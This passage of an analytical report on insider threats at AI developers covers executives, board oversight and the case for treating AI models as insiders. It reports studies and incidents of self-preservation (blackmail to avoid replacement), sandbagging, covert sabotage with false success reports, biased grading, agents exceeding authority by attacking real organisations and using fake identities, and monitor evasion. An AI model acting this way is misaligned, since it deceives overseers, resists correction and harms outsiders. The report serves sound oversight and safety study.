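The evidence that employees warned their leaders is reasonably good, since several people describe the same complaints and some of the weaknesses were real. The evidence about why the leaders didn't do more is much weaker, because Reuters's sources can describe what management did but have to infer the motive. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and there is an obvious commercial motive, since stronger security slows research and OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI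 and Anthropic also wanted an open research culture, because researchers like working in one and may do better work there. Executives who kept the code open for that reason may have made a bad decision without being corrupt.

People who worry about leaders may care less about motive than about who had the power to decide. If prosecutors are right that Abdulrahman Alfozan used OpenAI's own search tool to plan his recording, his eavesdropping and a management decision about access both contributed to the breach. Dismissing one engineer can leave everyone else with the same search tool. On this view, theft by staff partly results from choices that executives made years earlier.

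Leaders decide nearly everything about a company's security, so this argument can be stretched to blame them for any breach, even one that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. The argument is stronger when leaders received a specific warning, could reasonably have acted on it, and chose speed instead. Reuters' account suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but its five sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't yet compare the warnings with what management knew and did at the time.

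### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

A leader can also serve someone else's interests because of bribery, blackmail or affection. No public case shows this happening at the head of an AI developer.

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced the resignation of Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive for 33 years. Four days earlier, its board had opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. The reports concerned an alleged affair with Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman who had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Other reports alleged a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Nvidia gave no specific reason for the resignation, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*.

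Jensen Huang has acknowledged the relationship with Alice Huang. The Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel He Did Not Believe Woman With* (2026) reports that US officials believe she was a spy for China, but nobody has proved it in public. The attorney general said on the day of the resignation that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and CNN reported that officials disagreed about how strong the evidence was, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. China denies the allegation.

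Jensen Huang told two congressional committees on 1 December that he had not believed she was a spy, that the US government had never warned him about her, and that he did not believe he had given her confidential information. But he left his phone and other devices in a room with her, according to a congressman's account of his testimony in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He said he had no reason to think anything had happened to them.

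US intelligence officials reportedly suspected that China had recruited her to gather information and perhaps to influence Nvidia's position on selling advanced chips to China. None of the known spies and thieves at AI companies appear to have tried to influence a company's decisions. But nobody has shown publicly that the relationship changed any decision at Nvidia. Jensen Huang argues against strict export controls, but any chip seller has a commercial reason to do that, so outsiders could not easily tell a compromised chief executive from an ordinarily self-interested one by what they say in public.

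Nvidia's handling of his return is better documented. Its chair said the board did not intend to bring him back, but it did so days later (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump publicly called for his return on 22 November, the day before it was announced. Nvidia's shares fell by 24% during his 11-day absence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board*. The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour, and that input from senior government officials had made it confident his return posed no risk to national security.

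Trump later told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once the share price began to drop. Jensen Huang denies that the president put pressure on them. Either way, the board reinstated him before its investigation had finished. It may have had good evidence that he was safe to bring back, but it could not have known what else the investigators would find.

Security staff are in a weak position when the person they are worried about runs the company. "Security teams don't have a veto," says Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security chiefs, in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates that 90% of companies completely ignore the possibility that a spy might entrap an executive, because it makes people think of James Bond. He has seen many companies, but the figure sounds more like a frustrated guess than a measurement.

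### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Leaders can also openly announce decisions that alarm outsiders. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Critics have reason to dislike the change. Anthropic had gained some trust by making the promise, and it gave the promise up as competition made it harder to keep. Its leaders must now also judge whether the company has a significant lead over rivals whose unreleased models they can't see. Even if the reasons for the change were honourable, the new wording gives outsiders less protection than the old wording did.

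But deceit requires someone to say something false or hide something that others are entitled to know. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons, so employees could object or leave, customers could go elsewhere and legislators could decide that voluntary promises weren't enough. Toner's complaint about Altman is different because directors can't object to what is really happening if a chief executive gives them false information about safety processes.

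A contested decision is poor evidence of deceit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one leader in five would deceive people for personal gain. Suppose also that, under heavy competition, 90% of these leaders would drop an expensive promise to pause, but so would 60% of honest leaders, because they thought pausing alone was useless. If a leader drops the promise, the probability that he is deceitful rises from 20% to only about 27%. Now suppose that half of the deceitful leaders would misreport legal advice to get around a safety review, while 5% of the honest ones would do so by mistake. Proof that a leader had misreported it would raise the probability from 20% to about 71%.

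The exact figures don't matter much. What matters is how often an honest person would have done the same thing. Reasonable people disagree about whether to pause and how much to spend on security, so these choices reveal little about anyone's honesty. False statements reveal much more, but somebody first has to establish that they were false. (Openness isn't proof of innocence either. A self-interested leader who can get what he wants by announcing it has no need to lie.)

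### What the proposed checks can compel

A company's board has the strongest formal power over its chief executive because it can dismiss them. Many proposals therefore call for a committee of independent directors to oversee safety or security. OpenAI has such a committee, and its members have included Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. The company said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. According to Pulse Nigeria's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board clears him*, Nvidia announced a committee of independent directors for national security and export controls after reinstating Huang.

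Both companies' recent history suggests that a board's power to dismiss its chief executive is smaller in practice than on paper. OpenAI lost its chief executive for five days and Nvidia lost its own for 11 before their boards took them back. OpenAI's staff, who are supposed to be a check on a reckless leader, sided with him against the board. Both boards may have been right to reverse themselves. But a leader knows he is very hard to dismiss if his departure would make most of the staff quit or the share price fall sharply.

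Directors also depend on other people for information. Nvidia plans to hire a chief compliance officer, who could give its board another source. Pulse Nigeria wrote that the officer would report directly to a board committee, while WXXI News later said the officer would report to both the board and Jensen Huang, the chief executive. The difference matters because an officer who discovers something about Huang should not have to clear it with him first.

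Outside audits don't always prevent misconduct by a company's leaders, and they didn't at Enron. An outside auditor can examine what a company did and refuse to endorse it. But unless a law or contract gives it more power, it can't demand a document that the company withholds or stop a release. It may also check only whether the company followed its procedures. A leader who followed every procedure and still made a bad decision would pass Anthropic's outside review.

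Evaluators who work inside the company might do better, because they could watch tests as they happen instead of depending on an executive's summary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary, so the evaluators have only the access and authority the companies agree to give them. They would be most valuable if they could publish a warning without permission and if the chief executive couldn't end their contract for doing so.

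The White House accord of September 2026 combines several of these ideas. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may deter companies, but it depends on who the president is and whom he likes. Nvidia had signed the accord less than two months before Trump called for the return of its chief executive.

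California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects leaders who make honest mistakes. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Act does not let officials block a release, and it is unclear whether it covers misleading remarks made privately to a director.

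Courts and legislatures can compel people to answer questions under oath, but usually long after the event. Murati's account of the skipped safety review became public two and a half years after Altman's removal, and only because a billionaire with a competing company sued. Congress questioned Jensen Huang sooner, for nearly 12 hours, but the Republican chairman of one committee said Huang's most frequent answers were that he did not recall or did not know. Huang also told the committees he had been regularly deleting his messages, including those with the president, and would now keep them.

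## The case for treating the AI system as an insider

Some researchers think AI models should be counted as potential insider threats, alongside spies, thieves and executives, because a model in internal use may read the developer's code, run experiments, grade tests and talk to staff. If such a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, it already has access that a spy might spend years trying to get.

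In a memo on the US government's use of AI, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models should be treated as insiders. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They think models now meet both parts of their definition of insider risk, because models have authorised access and can take damaging actions. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have also done things that would be familiar offences if an employee did them. When a model secretly reports its employer to outsiders, it is leaking information. Copying its own weights to another computer may be theft, and tampering with its work is sabotage. Models can also reveal secrets by mistake.

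Treating a model as an insider doesn't require a view on whether it has intentions or feelings. A leak does the same damage even if the model was only imitating a fictional spy, so a security team can restrict a model's access without first settling what goes on inside it. But the next leak is harder to predict without knowing the cause. A model that oversteps its instructions to finish a difficult task will probably behave well when the tasks are easy, while one with a hidden aim might behave well until it has a chance to advance that aim.

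Pistillo and colleagues overstate their case when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. For example, a company can run thousands of copies of a model and can't threaten any of them with prison. They are more convincing when they warn that rules written for human insiders may not cover models at all. They want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke its access.

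### How much of the work models do

Models already do a large share of the work at AI developers. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the 26% figure rests partly on Claude's own judgment because Anthropic used its models to rate who was leading.

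OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

People at both companies still make the release decisions, so a model could distort a decision only by influencing what those people know or believe. It could fail a test on purpose, do safety research badly, or persuade someone to change their mind.

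### Failing a test on purpose

When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, they assume that it is performing as well as it can. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) warns that a model might recognise the test and underperform to avoid further training or new restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging.

At Larkfield, the invented company, the test lead could raise the score of its model, Heron, from 8 of 40 tasks to about 36 by allowing ten attempts at each task instead of one. This works only because Heron is trying to solve the tasks. If Heron deliberately held its success rate down to one attempt in 50, its chance of solving a given task in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and it would solve about 7 of the 40. Larkfield requires extra safeguards only if a model solves at least 20, so the test lead would report that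 Heron didn't need them, even after using the more careful method.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe some ways to catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Testers can vary the setting and see whether the model does better when nothing suggests it is being tested. They can also add random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks an ability should get gradually worse as the noise increases, but a sandbagging model may get better at first, because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability. Dassanayake and colleagues do not think such methods can yet give complete assurance.

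### Doing safety research badly

A model that helps with safety research could cause an error that its developer doesn't discover until much later. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested whether models would do this deliberately. They cast a model as the main research agent on a fictional safety project, with an automated auditor playing its colleagues. The team planned to remove some internal features from another AI model, including ones linked to introspection. According to messages planted in the scenario, the agent had already objected that this would leave the other model unable to withdraw its consent. The project lead had overruled it, restricted where it could post, and scheduled the experiment for that night.

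Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it altered the experiment so that nothing would be removed, waited for the experiment to finish, and posted a summary reporting success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions before release. Without those questions, the fictional team would have released the model believing they had changed it.

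Lynch and colleagues ran the same scenario 20 times on each of 11 other models. Kimi K2.6 made one undisclosed change, and the other ten models made none. Many models interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. An agent that openly blocks an experiment is disobeying its employer, but it doesn't leave the team with a false result.

Twenty runs can't establish a rate very precisely. Gemini's true rate of hidden sabotage in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, and a model that never did it in 20 runs might still do it up to 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also refined the scenario using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have produced hidden sabotage in other models.

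Lynch and colleagues also ran an experiment on grading. Developers increasingly use models to judge the behaviour of other models, and a biased judge could corrupt the evidence for a release decision without changing the model being tested. The researchers collected 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to work on mass surveillance. The judge had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was no in every record.

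The researchers told the judge that its developer would use "non-compliant" records to train future models not to make such refusals. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a wrong label would discourage refusals, the error rates fell to 17% and 3%, although the records and the correct answer had not changed.

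Clearer instructions, with a stricter definition of compliance, reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to about 7%, mostly because it gave no valid label in 76% of attempts. A developer can cope with a judge that declines to answer, because someone can then read the record. But even when given an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong label in 27% of attempts.

Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original version, between 1% and 14%. The gap may be due more to the choice of records than to differences between the models. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, and they did not search equally hard for subjects that might bias GPT or Gemini.

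A model can also falsify records because a person asks it to. In another of the scenarios, the founder of a failing start-up wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the accounts but refused to invent a board approval for it. The founder is the dishonest insider here, but a manager who wanted to hide a bad test result would once have needed help from a colleague, who might have refused or told someone.

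### Persuading the staff

Dassanayake and colleagues focus mainly on models that manipulate people. They define a manipulation attack as a misaligned model's attempt to sway employees' decisions in a way that benefits the model and harms the employees or the company. A model could change employees' incentives through bribes or blackmail, persuade them with arguments or by exploiting their emotions, or deceive them by lying or leaving something out.

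Some of their examples would be hard to recognise as attacks. A model might do useful safety research for months, then ask for wider access so that it could do more, adding that every day of delay could mean preventable suffering. Or an employee might become convinced that the model deserves moral consideration and that the restrictions on it are cruel, and argue in good faith for loosening them. A security team looking for bribes or foreign contacts would find none.

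Dassanayake and colleagues cite experiments on persuasion as evidence that models could manipulate a developer's staff. In one, GPT-4 did better than human debaters 64% of the time when it could tailor its arguments to a few personal details. In another, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. Changing a stranger's mind about a conspiracy theory is different from getting an engineer to hand over model weights, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet tested manipulation for such purposes. In 2025 they thought existing models were probably incapable of a sophisticated manipulation campaign, but developers have since replaced those models several times.

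Lynch and colleagues later staged a closer case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. The company was about to announce that its new model could resist a standard attack using 150 examples, but Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed against one using only 15. Atlas raised the problem with colleagues and then with the company's leaders, who said they were confident in the result.

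After the launch, the colleague in charge of the tests resigned and the older files disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher afraid of losing her job. The auditor playing Jenny had instructions never to suggest going outside the company. Atlas gave her the evidence, told her which outside routes were still open, and drafted the question she eventually posted to researchers at other companies. It also told her more than once that it would not ask her to sacrifice her career.

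Atlas is an unusual example of an insider threat, because the company's leaders were the ones misreporting a safety result. Lynch and colleagues accept that its internal complaints were reasonable, but object to what it did after the leaders told it to stop. Atlas had good grounds for suspicion in this scenario, but another model could take the same steps because it had misread a file.

The researchers could not reliably count this kind of coaching automatically, so they did not estimate how often it happens. They did count cases in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 3 of 20 runs, six models did it once each, and another six never did.

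#### What a developer would have to show

Dassanayake and colleagues want developers to address manipulation as part of a safety case before using a model internally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system carries an acceptably low risk. They describe three kinds of argument a developer could make.

An inability argument holds that the model could not manipulate staff even if it tried. The direct evidence would come from tests on human volunteers. The researchers suggest, as an example standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if every attempt failed, a developer would need about 4,600 independent attempts per task to reach that confidence, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.01. A developer could instead show that the model lacks some ability it would need, such as long-term planning or an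 understanding of what other people believe. That evidence is weaker, because a model might find a method that doesn't need the missing ability.

In a control argument, the developer claims that its safeguards would stop a model's attempt to manipulate employees. Testers would train a stand-in model to manipulate people, try it on volunteers in a realistic setting, and measure how often the safeguards failed. The developer would then have to show that the volunteers were at least as easy to sway as its most susceptible employee, and that the stand-in was at least as manipulative as the real model could be. The second requirement gets harder to meet as models approach the skill of human experts.

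In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not try to manipulate people. As evidence, the developer might test the model in tempting but fake situations, or use training records to show that it had learned not to manipulate. Dassanayake and colleagues think this evidence is not yet enough, because a model might behave well only because it has recognised the test. But they expect developers to need trustworthiness arguments eventually, once models are too capable for the other two arguments to work.

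### The blackmail experiments and their critics

The best-known evidence that a model might act against the company using it comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Most versions of the test also gave the model a business goal, such as serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that day with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

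"Agentic Misalignment" tested whether models would blackmail an executive who planned to replace them, without telling them to do so. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96 times and GPT-4.1 did 80 times, while Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers added to the prompt. In another scenario, where the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal but nobody threatened to replace it, all 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor at least some of the time.

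Anthropic also ran versions with neither a threat nor a conflict, and the misbehaviour disappeared except for one leak in 100 runs by Llama 4 Maverick. So the models weren't blackmailing people at random. Directly instructing them not to misbehave helped only partly, reducing Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Critics can reasonably object that the experiment is too contrived to reveal much about ordinary use. Anthropic wrote the story so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the shutdown. Other employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the rest of the board could not be reached. The researchers kept revising the prompts to make two of their own models misbehave more often. They also acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have encouraged the models to use the affair as leverage, much as readers expect a prominent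 detail in a story to matter later.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this objection. It concluded that Claude had probably treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools such as email. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

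But a model that acts out a story can still do harm. The Next Web (2026) points out that Kyle would receive the same message whether it came from genuine self-preservation or a perfect imitation of it. Real inboxes also contain affairs, sackings and changes of strategy, though rarely all at once. And when Claude Opus 4 had to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it called the situation real and 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. A model's stated reasoning may not be its actual reasoning, so this result is suggestive at most, but it makes the artificiality of the setting less reassuring.

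Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. Kutasov and colleagues give reasons to be careful with this result. When they trained an experimental model on scenarios resembling the test, it blackmailed less but did no better on separate checks for misbehaviour, so this kind of training can hide a problem from the people looking for it. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than some later models.

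The researchers had more success training Claude on conversations in which it gave thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. On the blackmail scenarios and similar tests, this worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger that imitated those tests, and it also improved the model's behaviour more widely. But new failures appeared in the sabotage and grading experiments of summer 2026, some in Claude models that Anthropic released after making these changes.

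Contrived scenarios are useful for finding out what a model can do and for studying why it does it. Developers can't use them to estimate how often the model will behave the same way at work, because nobody knows how often its work resembles the scenario. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave such demonstrations little weight when it assessed the risk at leading developers.

### Agents and real targets

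METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises actual incidents drawn from published reports, private disclosures by companies and METR's own tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

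METR reached this view before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

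The incident was real, and 700 agents attacking a company is alarming whatever they were after. But the evidence points to the pursuit of a test score, not hostility to OpenAI or Hugging Face. That motive still matters for release decisions, because an agent that works out what the scorer rewards may get a high score it hasn't earned. This would make the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, leading to unnecessary caution, and safer than it is on a test of whether it respects limits.

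Later that month, agents in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tried to manipulate people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly maintained software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, according to Scientific American. The maintainer refused. DHInsights reports that the agent also lied to the maintainer and altered the record when caught. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and reports no known harm.

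AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agents' efforts to complete the task, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests creating fake identities* (2026). If so, it falls outside Dassanayake and colleagues' definition of a manipulation attack, which requires a model with a misaligned goal, though that may have made little difference to the maintainer.

The AISI incident may be more relevant to AI developers than a story about a model plotting to escape. An agent that will deceive a stranger to complete a task might also deceive a colleague. Suppose Larkfield told Heron to get its own release paperwork approved by Friday. Heron could leave a bad result out of the summary simply because it treated approval as the task, without any wish for freedom or power. This is an inference from how agents have treated outsiders, and no public case shows an agent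 manipulating its developer's staff into a release.

Other companies disclosed similar breaches that summer. Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, and in one case had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Meta said one of its models had breached an outside company, according to DHInsights. All these agents were in security tests, where developers ask them to attack something, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how a model would behave in routine work such as answering email.

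OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had also stopped a training run on 20 September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot without permission.

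The testers found a problem and OpenAI dropped a planned launch, which is some evidence that a developer's checks can work. It doesn't show that the model had hostile aims, because a model can exceed its authority just by going too far to complete a task. It also doesn't show that OpenAI would have caught a model that behaved well only during tests.

### What a report on internal use must cover

A risk assessment done only at public release misses the period of internal use, when the model may be writing code, running experiments and helping to test its successor.

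California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These developers must also explain in their published frameworks how they handle the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Act leaves most of the detail to the developers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a fuller example of what such an assessment might contain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, rather than a single model at release, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. It grouped the evidence under means, motive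 and opportunity.

METR assessed means by asking what harmful actions the agents could take. It found that they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR assessed motive by examining past incidents and what the companies' training rewarded.

To assess opportunity, METR looked at whether safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. The companies' monitoring had caught many cases of bad behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled some of the monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also covered the researcher's notes and planning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same,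 since they need to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

METR then asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop over the following months.

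The Hugging Face attack, about four months later, suggests that the condition about an active investigation matters a great deal, because a company can't investigate agents it doesn't yet suspect. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the discovery that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible came on 20 July.

A useful report also has to disclose the limits on its authors. METR's agreements did not let the companies veto the published report, but any of them could have quietly withdrawn from the exercise before approving the use of its confidential information. The companies could also redact details, and METR disclosed redactions only when it thought they mattered to its conclusions. METR admitted that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were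 neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell what it left out.

All this suggests that a report on internal use should list the models in use, including unreleased ones, and what each can read, change or approve. It should describe incidents and near misses, and how the monitoring performed when somebody tried to defeat it. Dassanayake and colleagues would add a separate argument about manipulation, because a review of software security could miss an agent that works by persuading people. The report should also identify any evidence that came from the models under assessment. Anthropic did this for its 26% figure, and it matters even more for safety tests, given how often Claude judges gave a false label to protect behaviour they approved of.

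## The case against tighter insider controls

Companies that fear insiders usually respond with background checks, limits on what each person can read, monitoring of messages and devices, and rules about talking to outsiders. Critics accept that insiders can do harm but argue that these controls can damage research, fall unfairly on foreign staff, hold back careful developers and silence employees who would otherwise warn of danger.

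### Open discussion and hidden mistakes

AI research grew out of universities, where people show unfinished work to anyone who might improve it. A researcher who can read a colleague's code may find a use for it that the colleague missed, or notice that a test is broken. Compartments let each team see only what its own task requires, so teams lose help from colleagues they would not have thought to ask.

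Some recent safety work has depended on this kind of openness. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a 2025 paper, before they joined OpenAI, on preserving models' "chain of thought", the written notes in which a model works through a problem. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In summer 2026 some AI researchers were discussing new designs for models that would write down less of their reasoning. Balesni posted an outsider's proposal against such designs in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. In a strictly compartmented company, a safety researcher might learn about such a design only after colleagues had built it.

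Letting more people read a safety analysis makes it more likely that someone will catch an error, but also that a spy will read it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each reader has a 2% chance of noticing a serious error. Ten readers would catch it about 18% of the time and 100 readers about 87%. If one employee in 4,300 is a spy, roughly the rate needed to make Jacob Coxon's unsupported estimate correct, there is a 2% chance that a spy is among the 100. With 5,000 readers, someone would almost certainly catch the error, but the chance that a spy was among them would rise to about 69%. Real readers aren't independent of one another, but the benefit of adding readers probably levels off sooner than the risk does, which favours sharing work widely over sharing it with everyone.

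Outsiders have reportedly reached widely shared staff channels at both OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV reports that a hacker took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2023, and that the company said he had reached only Slack channels open to all its staff. In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had reached channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive model details. An outsider who takes over one employee's account can read whatever that employee can.

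Restricting access to the weights does little harm to discussion, because nobody needs to read them to debate a test. Model designs are harder to handle, because rivals would like to steal them but safety researchers need to discuss them if a new design makes a model harder to monitor. Anthropic recently promised METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but excluded model architectures because it thought they were especially likely to leak. This may be a sensible compromise, but it could keep METR from seeing a problem in the architecture.

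### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

American AI developers rely heavily on people from abroad. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite a count showing that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China.

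The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was supposed to combat economic espionage, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. According to Navy Times (2026), prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges.

The Justice Department's China Initiative had a mixed record. A 2021 MIT Technology Review database of its cases showed that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter, with many cases still open. Prosecutors convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets. They also arrested Gang Chen, an MIT professor, but dropped the case a year later after learning that he had not been required to disclose the ties they accused him of hiding. When the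 department ended the initiative, it said it had found no bias in the prosecutions but admitted that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, has revived suspicion of foreign staff. In November 2026 Amy Kremer, who chairs a campaign group called Humans First, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint. Her worry has some basis, because a government can more easily put pressure on someone whose family it can reach. But Ahmad Abouammo, whom Saudi Arabia recruited at Twitter, was an American citizen. A ban on foreign nationals would also exclude many honest people. If half of 10,000 employees are foreign nationals, and they include all of the two or three spies implied by Coxon's estimate, a ban would exclude around 2,000 honest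 people for every spy.

A rule based on nationality has already disrupted Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

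Khawam and Schnabel would instead vet people according to how much damage their access could do. Most employees would only be checked for legal status and against official lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons and cyber abilities would face a review of their travel, finances and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something closer to a government security clearance, with checks that continue after hiring.

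Individual vetting is much fairer than a nationality ban, but nationality would still matter. An engineer with parents in Shanghai has more foreign contacts to explain than one with parents in Ohio, even if both are loyal. Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge that export rules for military technology would probably force developers to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons tests. They also suggest that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation, partly because California law can entitle job candidates to a copy of a background report. That would protect the intelligence, but a wrongly rejected engineer would have very little information with which to contest the decision.

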